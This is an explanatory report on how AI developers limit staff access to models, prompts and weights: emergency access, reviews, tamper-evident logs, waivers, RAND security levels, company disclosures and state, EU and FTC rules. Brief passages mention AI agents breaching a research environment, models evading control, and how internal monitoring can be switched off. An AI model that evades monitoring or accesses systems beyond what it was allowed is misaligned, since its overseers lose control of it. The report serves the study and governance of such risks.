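At 2 a.m. on Friday, the new prompt makes the chatbot start insulting customers, and everyone who could approve a fix is asleep. The engineer on call enters a reason and gets emergency access for an hour. The software immediately alerts the security team, and the next day someone outside the launch team reviews what the engineer did.

Emergency access lets an engineer fix a fault when no approver is available, but the engineer could also do harm for an hour before anyone checks. The company can limit that harm by allowing the engineer only to restore the last approved prompt or shut the chatbot down. Emergency access would not cover writing a new prompt or switching off a filter, since few emergencies require removing a safeguard.

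A written definition of an emergency, for example that the product is harming users now, helps keep staff from treating a launch deadline as one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about its models' behaviour is false. The same default would suit alerts about staff access, because whoever wanted to continue would have to show that continuing was safe. The evidence for emergency access comes mainly from theoretical models like Zhao and Johnson's, so its effect has been argued for rather than measured.

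A week later, the prompt's owner reviews the list of people who can edit it. Time-limited grants have already ended, so the list should be short enough to read carefully. Any grant the owner doesn't confirm ends automatically, so old access doesn't persist just because someone ignored the review. It can still persist if the owner approves everything by habit. If another launch is coming, the team may want to postpone the review, but unconfirmed grants should still end on the planned date. Researchers found that reviewers at one organisation removed only 1.2% of grants.

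The following month, the engineer changes teams. Updating the personnel records automatically removes all access from the old job, and the new manager requests whatever the engineer needs next. This keeps people from accumulating access with every move, but it doesn't cover lent keys or copied files. The launch team may ask to keep the engineer's access for a few weeks in case questions come up, which is reasonable if the extension has an end date.

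Access may still work after the request to remove it has been closed in the IT system, so someone has to try the old login and keys to check. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports a similar problem with security repairs, where follow-up checks found a gap between the repairs engineers had added to the code and those actually running. Former employees have taken part in past insider attacks, which suggests that prompt removal is worthwhile, but no one has measured how many attacks it prevents.

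All these steps depend on logs that administrators can't alter. Each system sends its records to a separate store controlled by another team. The launch team's administrators can add entries to this store but can't edit or delete them. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an earlier entry breaks the sequence. An administrator may still be able to switch off recording before misusing access, so the store should raise an alert when entries stop arriving.

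Keeping and reading detailed logs can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself, so a team short of chips before a launch would free a lot of capacity by switching monitoring off. Plain access logs cost far less. Engineers can test whether a log store reveals altered entries, but the evidence that logging deters people comes mostly from surveys that ask them what they would do.

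In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company is designing systems in which several independent controls have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe. But the controls may not be independent, because deadlines can weaken them all at the same time. Suppose an improper change has to get past four controls, each of which fails 5% of the time in ordinary weeks and 50% of the time in launch weeks, and one week in ten is a launch week. Each control then fails 9.5% of the time on average. If their failures were independent, all four would fail together about once in 12,000 attempts. Because they all weaken in launch weeks, they would fail together about once in 160.

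Adding a fifth control with the same weakness would reduce this to about once in 320. Keeping one of the original four at its usual 5% failure rate during launches would reduce it to about once in 1,600. The safety officer is a good candidate for that control, if the launch team has no say over the officer's job.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls on model weights. The company requires a second approval and limits how fast data can leave. It also makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, allows only approved devices to connect to systems that contain weights, and rejects even valid logins from outside approved networks. At a limit of ten megabytes a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 56 hours, which would give the security team time to notice.

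The report doesn't state the limit, how often the second employee refuses, or whether that employee can belong to the same team. Anthropic redacted part of its description of two-person approval for public safety reasons.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledged errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while it was developing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't think the errors posed a significant risk with that model, but wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic's technical staff can read the text it redacted from the document. The company also planned to show that text to some outside reviewers, and to ask all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check because a company might otherwise redact the description of a control just because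 the control is weak.

Employees can check more than the public can, because all full-time staff receive the complete version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its safety goals, while outsiders get a redacted one. Anthropic's public archive of past goals, *Previous goals*, shows that the company declared a goal on internal red-teaming complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date, but readers can't judge how good the work was. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions an outside certificate for its AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence of organised governance, but it doesn't show that a particular key stopped working on time.

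OpenAI has published less about who approves what. According to Maginative's summary, the company's earlier account of its research infrastructure mentioned approval by several people for access to unreleased weights and for infrastructure changes. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges and was improving its security logs. It gave no figures for either and didn't say who approves access. In a document for its OpenAI for Countries programme, it promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of all personnel with access to its systems and models. Outsiders can't test that promise without knowing what the oversight consists of.

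OpenAI has been much more specific about repairing software than about access. It reports that more than 250 people took part in one security sprint and closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. It could publish similar totals for access, such as the number of old grants it removed, without helping an attacker much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* says that OpenAI uses AI models to search for excessive permissions, so it may already have these totals.

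A strict system with only two levels can increase excess access, because people who need some access to do their work will ask for all of it. When OpenAI divided its research into compartments, some employees found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the system.

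Anthropic's *Frontier model security* says that major technology companies already widely use a control under which nobody has persistent access to critical live systems. Staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The document argues that even small AI developers can do the same.

Google has documented a control called Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the software that runs programs across its data centres. For the services it covers, an automatic check requires that a second engineer reviewed the code and that a trusted system built the program from that code. The build system also signs a record of the program's origin, or provenance. This prevents an engineer from getting one version approved and then running another.

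In the launch example, this kind of check would compare the prompt that reaches the model with the one the second engineer approved. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied information from Google and didn't need to change a running program. Google's description explains how the check should prevent misuse, but doesn't measure how much it has prevented.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on protecting model weights. Its recommendations included keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It warned that adequate security might require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identified 38 attack methods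 and set out five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insider threats, while level 4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers.

Weights are large files that a company can keep in one place, but a training method may be short enough to explain in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to such methods and adds six kinds of attack, including looking over someone's shoulder. It also warns that internal AI tools may show staff information from projects they have no permission to see. Because companies can't lock all this knowledge in one system, the report relies mainly on dividing projects into compartments, so that fewer people know the whole of a project at each higher level.

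The newer report also says at which level a company should introduce each access control. At level 2, the company assigns access by role and follows set procedures when employees leave. At level 3, it gives privileged access only when it is needed and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. At level 4, it adds a two-person rule for the most sensitive ideas, mandatory holidays and job rotation. A holiday can expose misuse because a substitute has to do the work and may notice a strange setting or a missing log. A company under launch pressure will want to cancel holidays for the staff it can least spare, but they may be the people whose work nobody else has seen.

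Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to weights. RAND does not call for the same control on access to ideas until level 4. The rule is much more disruptive for ideas, because researchers discuss them all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to constrain work noticeably and levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole organisation operates.

These levels are based on the judgement of specialists, who rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be for different attackers. They thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees and exposed passwords, which supports removing access promptly. But they did not measure how many attacks each level stops, and RAND leaves developers to decide whether a level is worth the cost.

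*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI developers at roughly RAND's level 3. This is one commentator's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from the threats it aims to stop, since level 3 is supposed to stop insider threats.

### Who may waive a control

Suppose the manager responsible for the launch asks afterwards to keep the filter off the test account for another month. The manager should be able to request this waiver but not grant it, because the manager bears much of the burden of a delay but little of the harm a waiver could cause. A security officer may have the opposite bias. Under one workable rule, the head of security may grant waivers of up to seven days, and longer ones need approval from both the chief executive and a board member. Each waiver needs a reason, an end date and a named person responsible for it.

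The company also needs to limit how many waivers are open at once. If staff open five a week and each lasts four weeks, 20 are open at any time. If renewals stretch the average to 26 weeks, the same rate leaves 130 open. With a limit of 20, a manager who wants a waiver may first have to persuade another team to close one. A maximum age for each waiver, counted from its first approval, prevents endless renewals.

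If the head of security reports to the head of product, the person who promised the launch date also sets the security head's pay. Reporting to the chief executive instead helps only partly, because the chief executive wants the launch too. A board committee could meet the head of security without other executives present, and the company could require the committee's consent before dismissing the head of security.

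OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response* lists "enabling researchers" among the security team's principles. That is sensible, because staff tend to work around a team that only refuses, but it means the same people have to help researchers and restrain them. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Safety and access security are different jobs, but both raise a similar worry that nobody has a clear duty to refuse if everyone shares the responsibility and the deadline.

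According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. Anthropic thereby at least recognises the problem of leaders who can approve their own requests. Zvi argues that Anthropic should try very hard to meet any standard it wants to require of everyone, and doubts that its policy makes it do so.

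A company can also avoid waivers by loosening the rule itself. thezvi argues that a company that can never relax its rules can never make them strict. But he argues it should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule in response to a pending event. A developer could apply this by banning permanent changes to its access rules in the 30 days before a launch. Such a ban would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its insider standard just before it released Claude Opus 4.

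In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of projects involving its Astra model on hold until they met the new security standard, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, so the projects most useful for controlling Astra waited less. This account comes from OpenAI's own statements, and the company did not say whether any project got a waiver.

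Directors can notice that waivers are accumulating only if someone tells them how many are open, who granted them, how old the oldest is and which emergency uses nobody has examined. Since April 2026, Anthropic has required itself to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, and the Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. The people giving a briefing can leave out whatever embarrasses them, so trustees and directors should also be able to open the full list and pick entries to check. The argument for all these governance rules is based on incentives, and nobody has measured their effect on misuse.

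### Measures of access health

A developer can't realistically find out whether its controls work by counting misuses. Suppose that 1,000 grants lead to 0.5 misuses a year and that a new control halves this. If the company compared 1,000 grants under the control with 1,000 without it, it would need more than 90 years for an 80% chance of a statistically convincing result. Other signs change faster, although staff can manipulate all of them:

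| Measure | What a bad result suggests | How staff can game it | A version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grants unused for 90 days | People hold access they don't need | Run a script that uses every permission | Count only use connected to a recorded task |
| Share of grants removed at review | Reviewers approve by habit | Remove grants and restore them a day later | Plant excessive grants and count how many reviewers remove |
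| Median age of safeguard exemptions | Temporary exemptions have become permanent | Close an exemption and reopen it | Count from the first approval and report the oldest |
| Time from job change to removal | Access follows people between teams | Close the request without ending the access | Test old logins and keys |
| Share of emergency uses examined within two days | Emergency access has become a shortcut | Tick the box without reading the log | Have an outsider re-examine a sample |

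Some of these figures can mislead even if nobody games them. If reviewers remove only 1% of grants, they may be careless, or the company may have almost no excess access to remove. The planted grants distinguish between these explanations, because careful reviewers will remove them even when there is little else to remove. A median can also hide the worst cases. If six exemptions are two days old and five are 300 days old, the median age is two days.

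Tying managers' pay to figures on access will probably improve the figures, whether or not access itself improves. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on reducing the share of unused grants can remove rarely used access that staff still need, and nobody may notice until an outage. The company could tell whether a clean-up had removed too much by counting the complaints and uses of emergency access that followed.

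Quarterly averages can also hide what happens just before a launch. If second engineers spend 20 minutes on each edit for eleven weeks and 30 seconds in the twelfth, the quarterly average still exceeds 18 minutes, assuming the same number of edits each week. Reporting launch weeks separately would reveal the drop. The launch team could respond by making its risky edits a week early, so an auditor should choose some of the reporting periods afterwards and calculate the figures from the protected logs.

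## What laws and regulators require

California requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. California does not require AI developers to report how many people have access to their models, or how quickly they remove access from people who change jobs. Each developer decides for itself how narrowly to grant access, who approves it and when it ends.

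### Plans that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. One is how the company protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees, so this is the law's most direct reference to insiders. The company must also describe how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, and how it reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use.

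Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's framework. If the framework lets a single manager approve access to weights, the company could give 500 people access that way without breaking the law. A company that promises two-person approval would break the law by skipping it once.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. The fine is small, but a careful lawyer may still advise the company to promise less.

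SB 53's duty to follow the published framework is still useful, because a developer that ignores its own access rules now risks legal consequences. A developer that makes a "material" change to its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed its insider standard in May 2025, before SB 53 existed, and called the change minor. Under SB 53, it would have had to publish a justification only if the change was material, and it could have released its new model before doing so.

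SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An insider who used an unfiltered model to design a virus could cause such an incident. An employee who directed a model through a cyberattack might not meet the definition, because a person was supervising the model. Political edits to a system prompt and snooping on users' conversations fall well outside the definition.

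The bill amending New York's RAISE Act, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in January, lists the same ten subjects as California's law. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

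New York's bill also gives its regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the power to consider additional reporting requirements if they would make AI safer or more transparent. The office could probably use this power to require developers to report how many staff have access to model weights, without another law.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a minimum standard. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. A company can't meet that duty by accurately describing weak protection. Signatories can use the Code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, while other developers must show it another way.

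The Code's security appendix also commits signatories to authorising access to unreleased weights only for people who need it, and to auditing that access at least every six months. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. The commitment covers weights, so it would not stop an engineer from editing a live system prompt.

The AI Act doesn't explicitly settle how far the European rules cover models that a company uses only internally. The Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. Signatories must tell the European AI Office, which oversees these models, how they use a model to develop or evaluate others, and must describe all their security measures to it.

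### What developers must report

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. In New York, the regulator would have to agree to any schedule other than every three months. Neither text specifies what an assessment must contain, so a developer that assesses only the risk from misbehaving models can send a summary that leaves out insiders.

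Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but insider theft rarely counts as one. Under both texts, unauthorised access to weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold a copy of the company's strongest model to a competitor, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. None of the insider cases at xAI, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic described earlier clearly fits the definition.

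| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Companies that sign it | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Insiders and weights | Publish and follow a plan | Publish and follow a detailed plan | Protect against insider threats | Publish and follow a plan that covers cybersecurity |
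| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Description of use for the AI Office | Regular summaries for the state's emergency agency |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
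| Staff who report problems | Specific protection for some employees | No section on the subject | Non-retaliation listed as a sign of a healthy risk culture | Specific protection for some employees, plus a wider ban on retaliation |

### Protection for staff who report problems

Employees can reveal access failures that a developer has left out of its reports. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not mention contractors, so a worker at an outside vendor who noticed that Anthropic's biological filters weren't running would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

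A covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has authority to investigate. The list omits journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, so the chapter would not protect the kind of outside contact at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

The report must also concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Protection therefore depends partly on what the developer's plan promises. If a company has promised two-person approval for access to weights, an administrator who sees colleagues skipping it can report a violation. Without that promise, the administrator needs reasonable cause to believe that the missing approval creates a catastrophic danger.

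An employee who qualifies for protection and sues has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Placing this burden on the developer helps employees because the developer usually holds the records of why it dismissed them.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but they don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This exception addresses part of the problem of executives controlling the people who investigate them. An anonymous report about an access grant may still reveal who wrote it if only three people knew about the grant.

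The New York bill has no whistleblower section, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which shows the enacted law, lists none either. By contrast, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes protections and internal reporting channels for covered employees in Illinois, along with a change to the state's general whistleblower law that bans retaliation for good-faith reports of violations.

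### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It resembles the other two state laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *new law establishes ai safety and transparency standards*, 2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

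The Illinois audit could cover access grants, depending on what the developer has promised in its framework. If the developer promises to remove old access within a day of a job change, the auditor can choose 50 people who changed teams and test their old logins. If it promises only "appropriate access controls", almost any arrangement will pass. An annual audit may therefore make developers follow their frameworks more closely but also give them another reason to keep those frameworks vague.

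The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, single-page document on 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to put internal controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

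In the AI accord they signed with Trump, companies promised controls to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This wording on access concerns what models do, and the four commitments don't cover which employees may use an unfiltered model or change a live prompt.

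An auditor could examine staff access under the US AI accord, because an employee with the right access can switch off a control, but the accord doesn't require it. The accord also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor might test hundreds of access grants while another's reads a policy document, and both companies could claim to have met their commitments.

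### The case against Ring

In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, brought a case against Ring, a home security camera maker owned by Amazon. The complaint alleged that Ring had given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to customers' videos whether or not their work required it.

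According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Ring, one employee watched thousands of recordings from women's cameras over several months in 2017, including some in bedrooms and bathrooms. A colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The Commission alleged that Ring could not determine how many other employees had done the same, because it had not monitored who watched which recordings.

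Ring settled the case while denying that it had broken the law. The settlement required it to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds and to delete some of the videos and any models or algorithms it had built from videos its staff had improperly reviewed. Ring also had to run a privacy and security programme that limits when people may watch customers' videos, require employees to use more than a password to log in, and undergo regular outside assessments.

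In 2024, the Commission announced that it was sending about $5.6 million to roughly 117,000 customers. It is harder to check whether the limits on staff access work, because the Commission does not routinely publish the outside assessments.

The Ring case is most relevant to AI developers' records of users' conversations. The Commission treated the overly broad access as unfair in itself, in addition to one employee's misuse of it. An AI developer that let its whole staff read private chats could face the same charge, even though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude the harm. The argument would be harder to apply to weights or research code, because their theft would harm the company first. Ring settled, so no court ruled on the Commission's argument.

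The order also came almost six years after the alleged spying, which is slow even compared with the 19 months Google took to discover Linwei Ding's copying. It is still much more specific than the state AI laws, because the Commission wrote it for a company whose failures it had already investigated. A legislature writing for every large developer would find it harder to be that specific, but it could still require all of them to remove access when people leave.

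The new state laws have had little time to produce comparable cases. New York and Illinois cannot penalise anyone under theirs until January 2027, when both laws take effect. California's attorney general has been able to sue under SB 53 since it took effect. From 2027, California will publish annual reports on critical safety incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so readers may not learn which developers had incidents.

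### A template for reporting on insiders

Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide partly because the laws leave so much unspecified. They propose that developers make a structured, evidence-based case that using a model internally is acceptably safe. The part on insiders covers whether an insider could do serious harm with the model, whether anyone is likely to want to, and whether the developer's controls would leave them an opportunity.

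To show what means an insider has to cause harm, a developer would compare its internal models with public ones. If an unreleased model gives no more help with a biological weapon than a public one does, access to it adds little to an insider's means. The developer would also report whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue that insiders lack the means to cause harm.

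As far as privacy law allows, evidence on motive includes background checks for high-risk jobs, breaches of security rules and the number of people flagged for concerning behaviour. This evidence is probably the least reliable of the three. A developer that flags only two people in a quarter may have loyal staff or a poor process for noticing disloyal ones. A foreign agent will also try hard to look normal.

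Most of the information about how access is granted falls under opportunity. The developer would report how many people have each kind of access, the criteria for granting it, and how many employees and contractors can use model versions with fewer filters. It would also report which uses it logs, which actions need several people's approval, and how well its controls performed in tests that imitate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

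These counts are useful only if they describe the access people really have. If Anthropic had counted approved safeguard exemptions in February 2026, it would have left out the roughly 50,000 people on its contractor platforms, because apparently nobody had approved their exemption. A count taken from the settings of the running systems might have included them. The template doesn't specify which method to use.

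The guide by Delaney and colleagues also leaves out some misuse that has happened. A change to a system prompt does not by itself bring a model within the guide's scope, so xAI's prompt edits would not have triggered a new report. The guide excludes harm that insiders cause by means other than internal models, such as reading a colleague's mailbox or hiding a recorder in a meeting room. These limits make sense for a guide to catastrophic risk, but a regulator that wanted a full picture of staff access would have to ask for more.

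Compared with Delaney and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues cover more models but go into less detail about insiders. Their proposal applies to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use the same model, while Delaney and colleagues concentrate on systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose who has access, which uses are forbidden, and what rules staff must follow. Their example disclosures don't include a separate count of people who can use models with fewer filters, or anything about background checks.

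Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American and European rules leave it unclear which internal systems they cover, check compliance at single points in time even though those systems keep changing, and leave regulators with much less information than developers have. As an example of unclear coverage, SB 53 requires a pre-release transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so a model that stays in-house doesn't need one.

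Access can also grow gradually between checks. If a developer gives 20 more people access to a model's weights each month, the total rises from 60 to 300 in a year, although no single month's increase looks alarming. Delaney and colleagues' template would reveal the growth because it includes a quarterly report and an update within 14 days of any change that undermines the previous safety argument.

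### Whether disclosure would help insiders

The main objection to such reports is that they could help a malicious insider, so Delaney and colleagues want developers to file this material confidentially. An engineer planning a theft would benefit from knowing how much data they could take before triggering an alarm, or which accounts nobody monitors. Anthropic has already published that it checks only 0.2% of some internal traffic, but it left the simple ways to disable its monitoring out of the public version.

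The objection is much weaker if a developer publishes only the number of people with access. An insider who has requested access already knows how approval works and gains little from learning that 30 or 300 other people hold the same access. Foreign recruiters would need names. Yet the public can learn a good deal from the number about how carefully the developer limits access.

Filing sensitive details in confidence answers most of the objection to disclosing them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a "specific need to know", which applies least privilege to the regulator itself. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

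Even a confidential filing gives more people access to sensitive information. If four authorities each let ten people read a developer's filing, and each reader independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 2% a year. The New York bill also lets the regulator share summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies, which could add many more readers. Regulators can reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive details at the developer's office without taking a copy.

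Secrecy also prevents researchers, journalists and competitors from pointing out a poor answer, so the regulator has to recognise it alone. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is of little use unless regulators can assess what they receive. An official who reads that 300 people can use a model with fewer filters needs to know whether the work requires 300 or 30. If developers published rough counts, outsiders could help judge this by comparing companies, while the details of alarms and monitoring stayed in the confidential filing.
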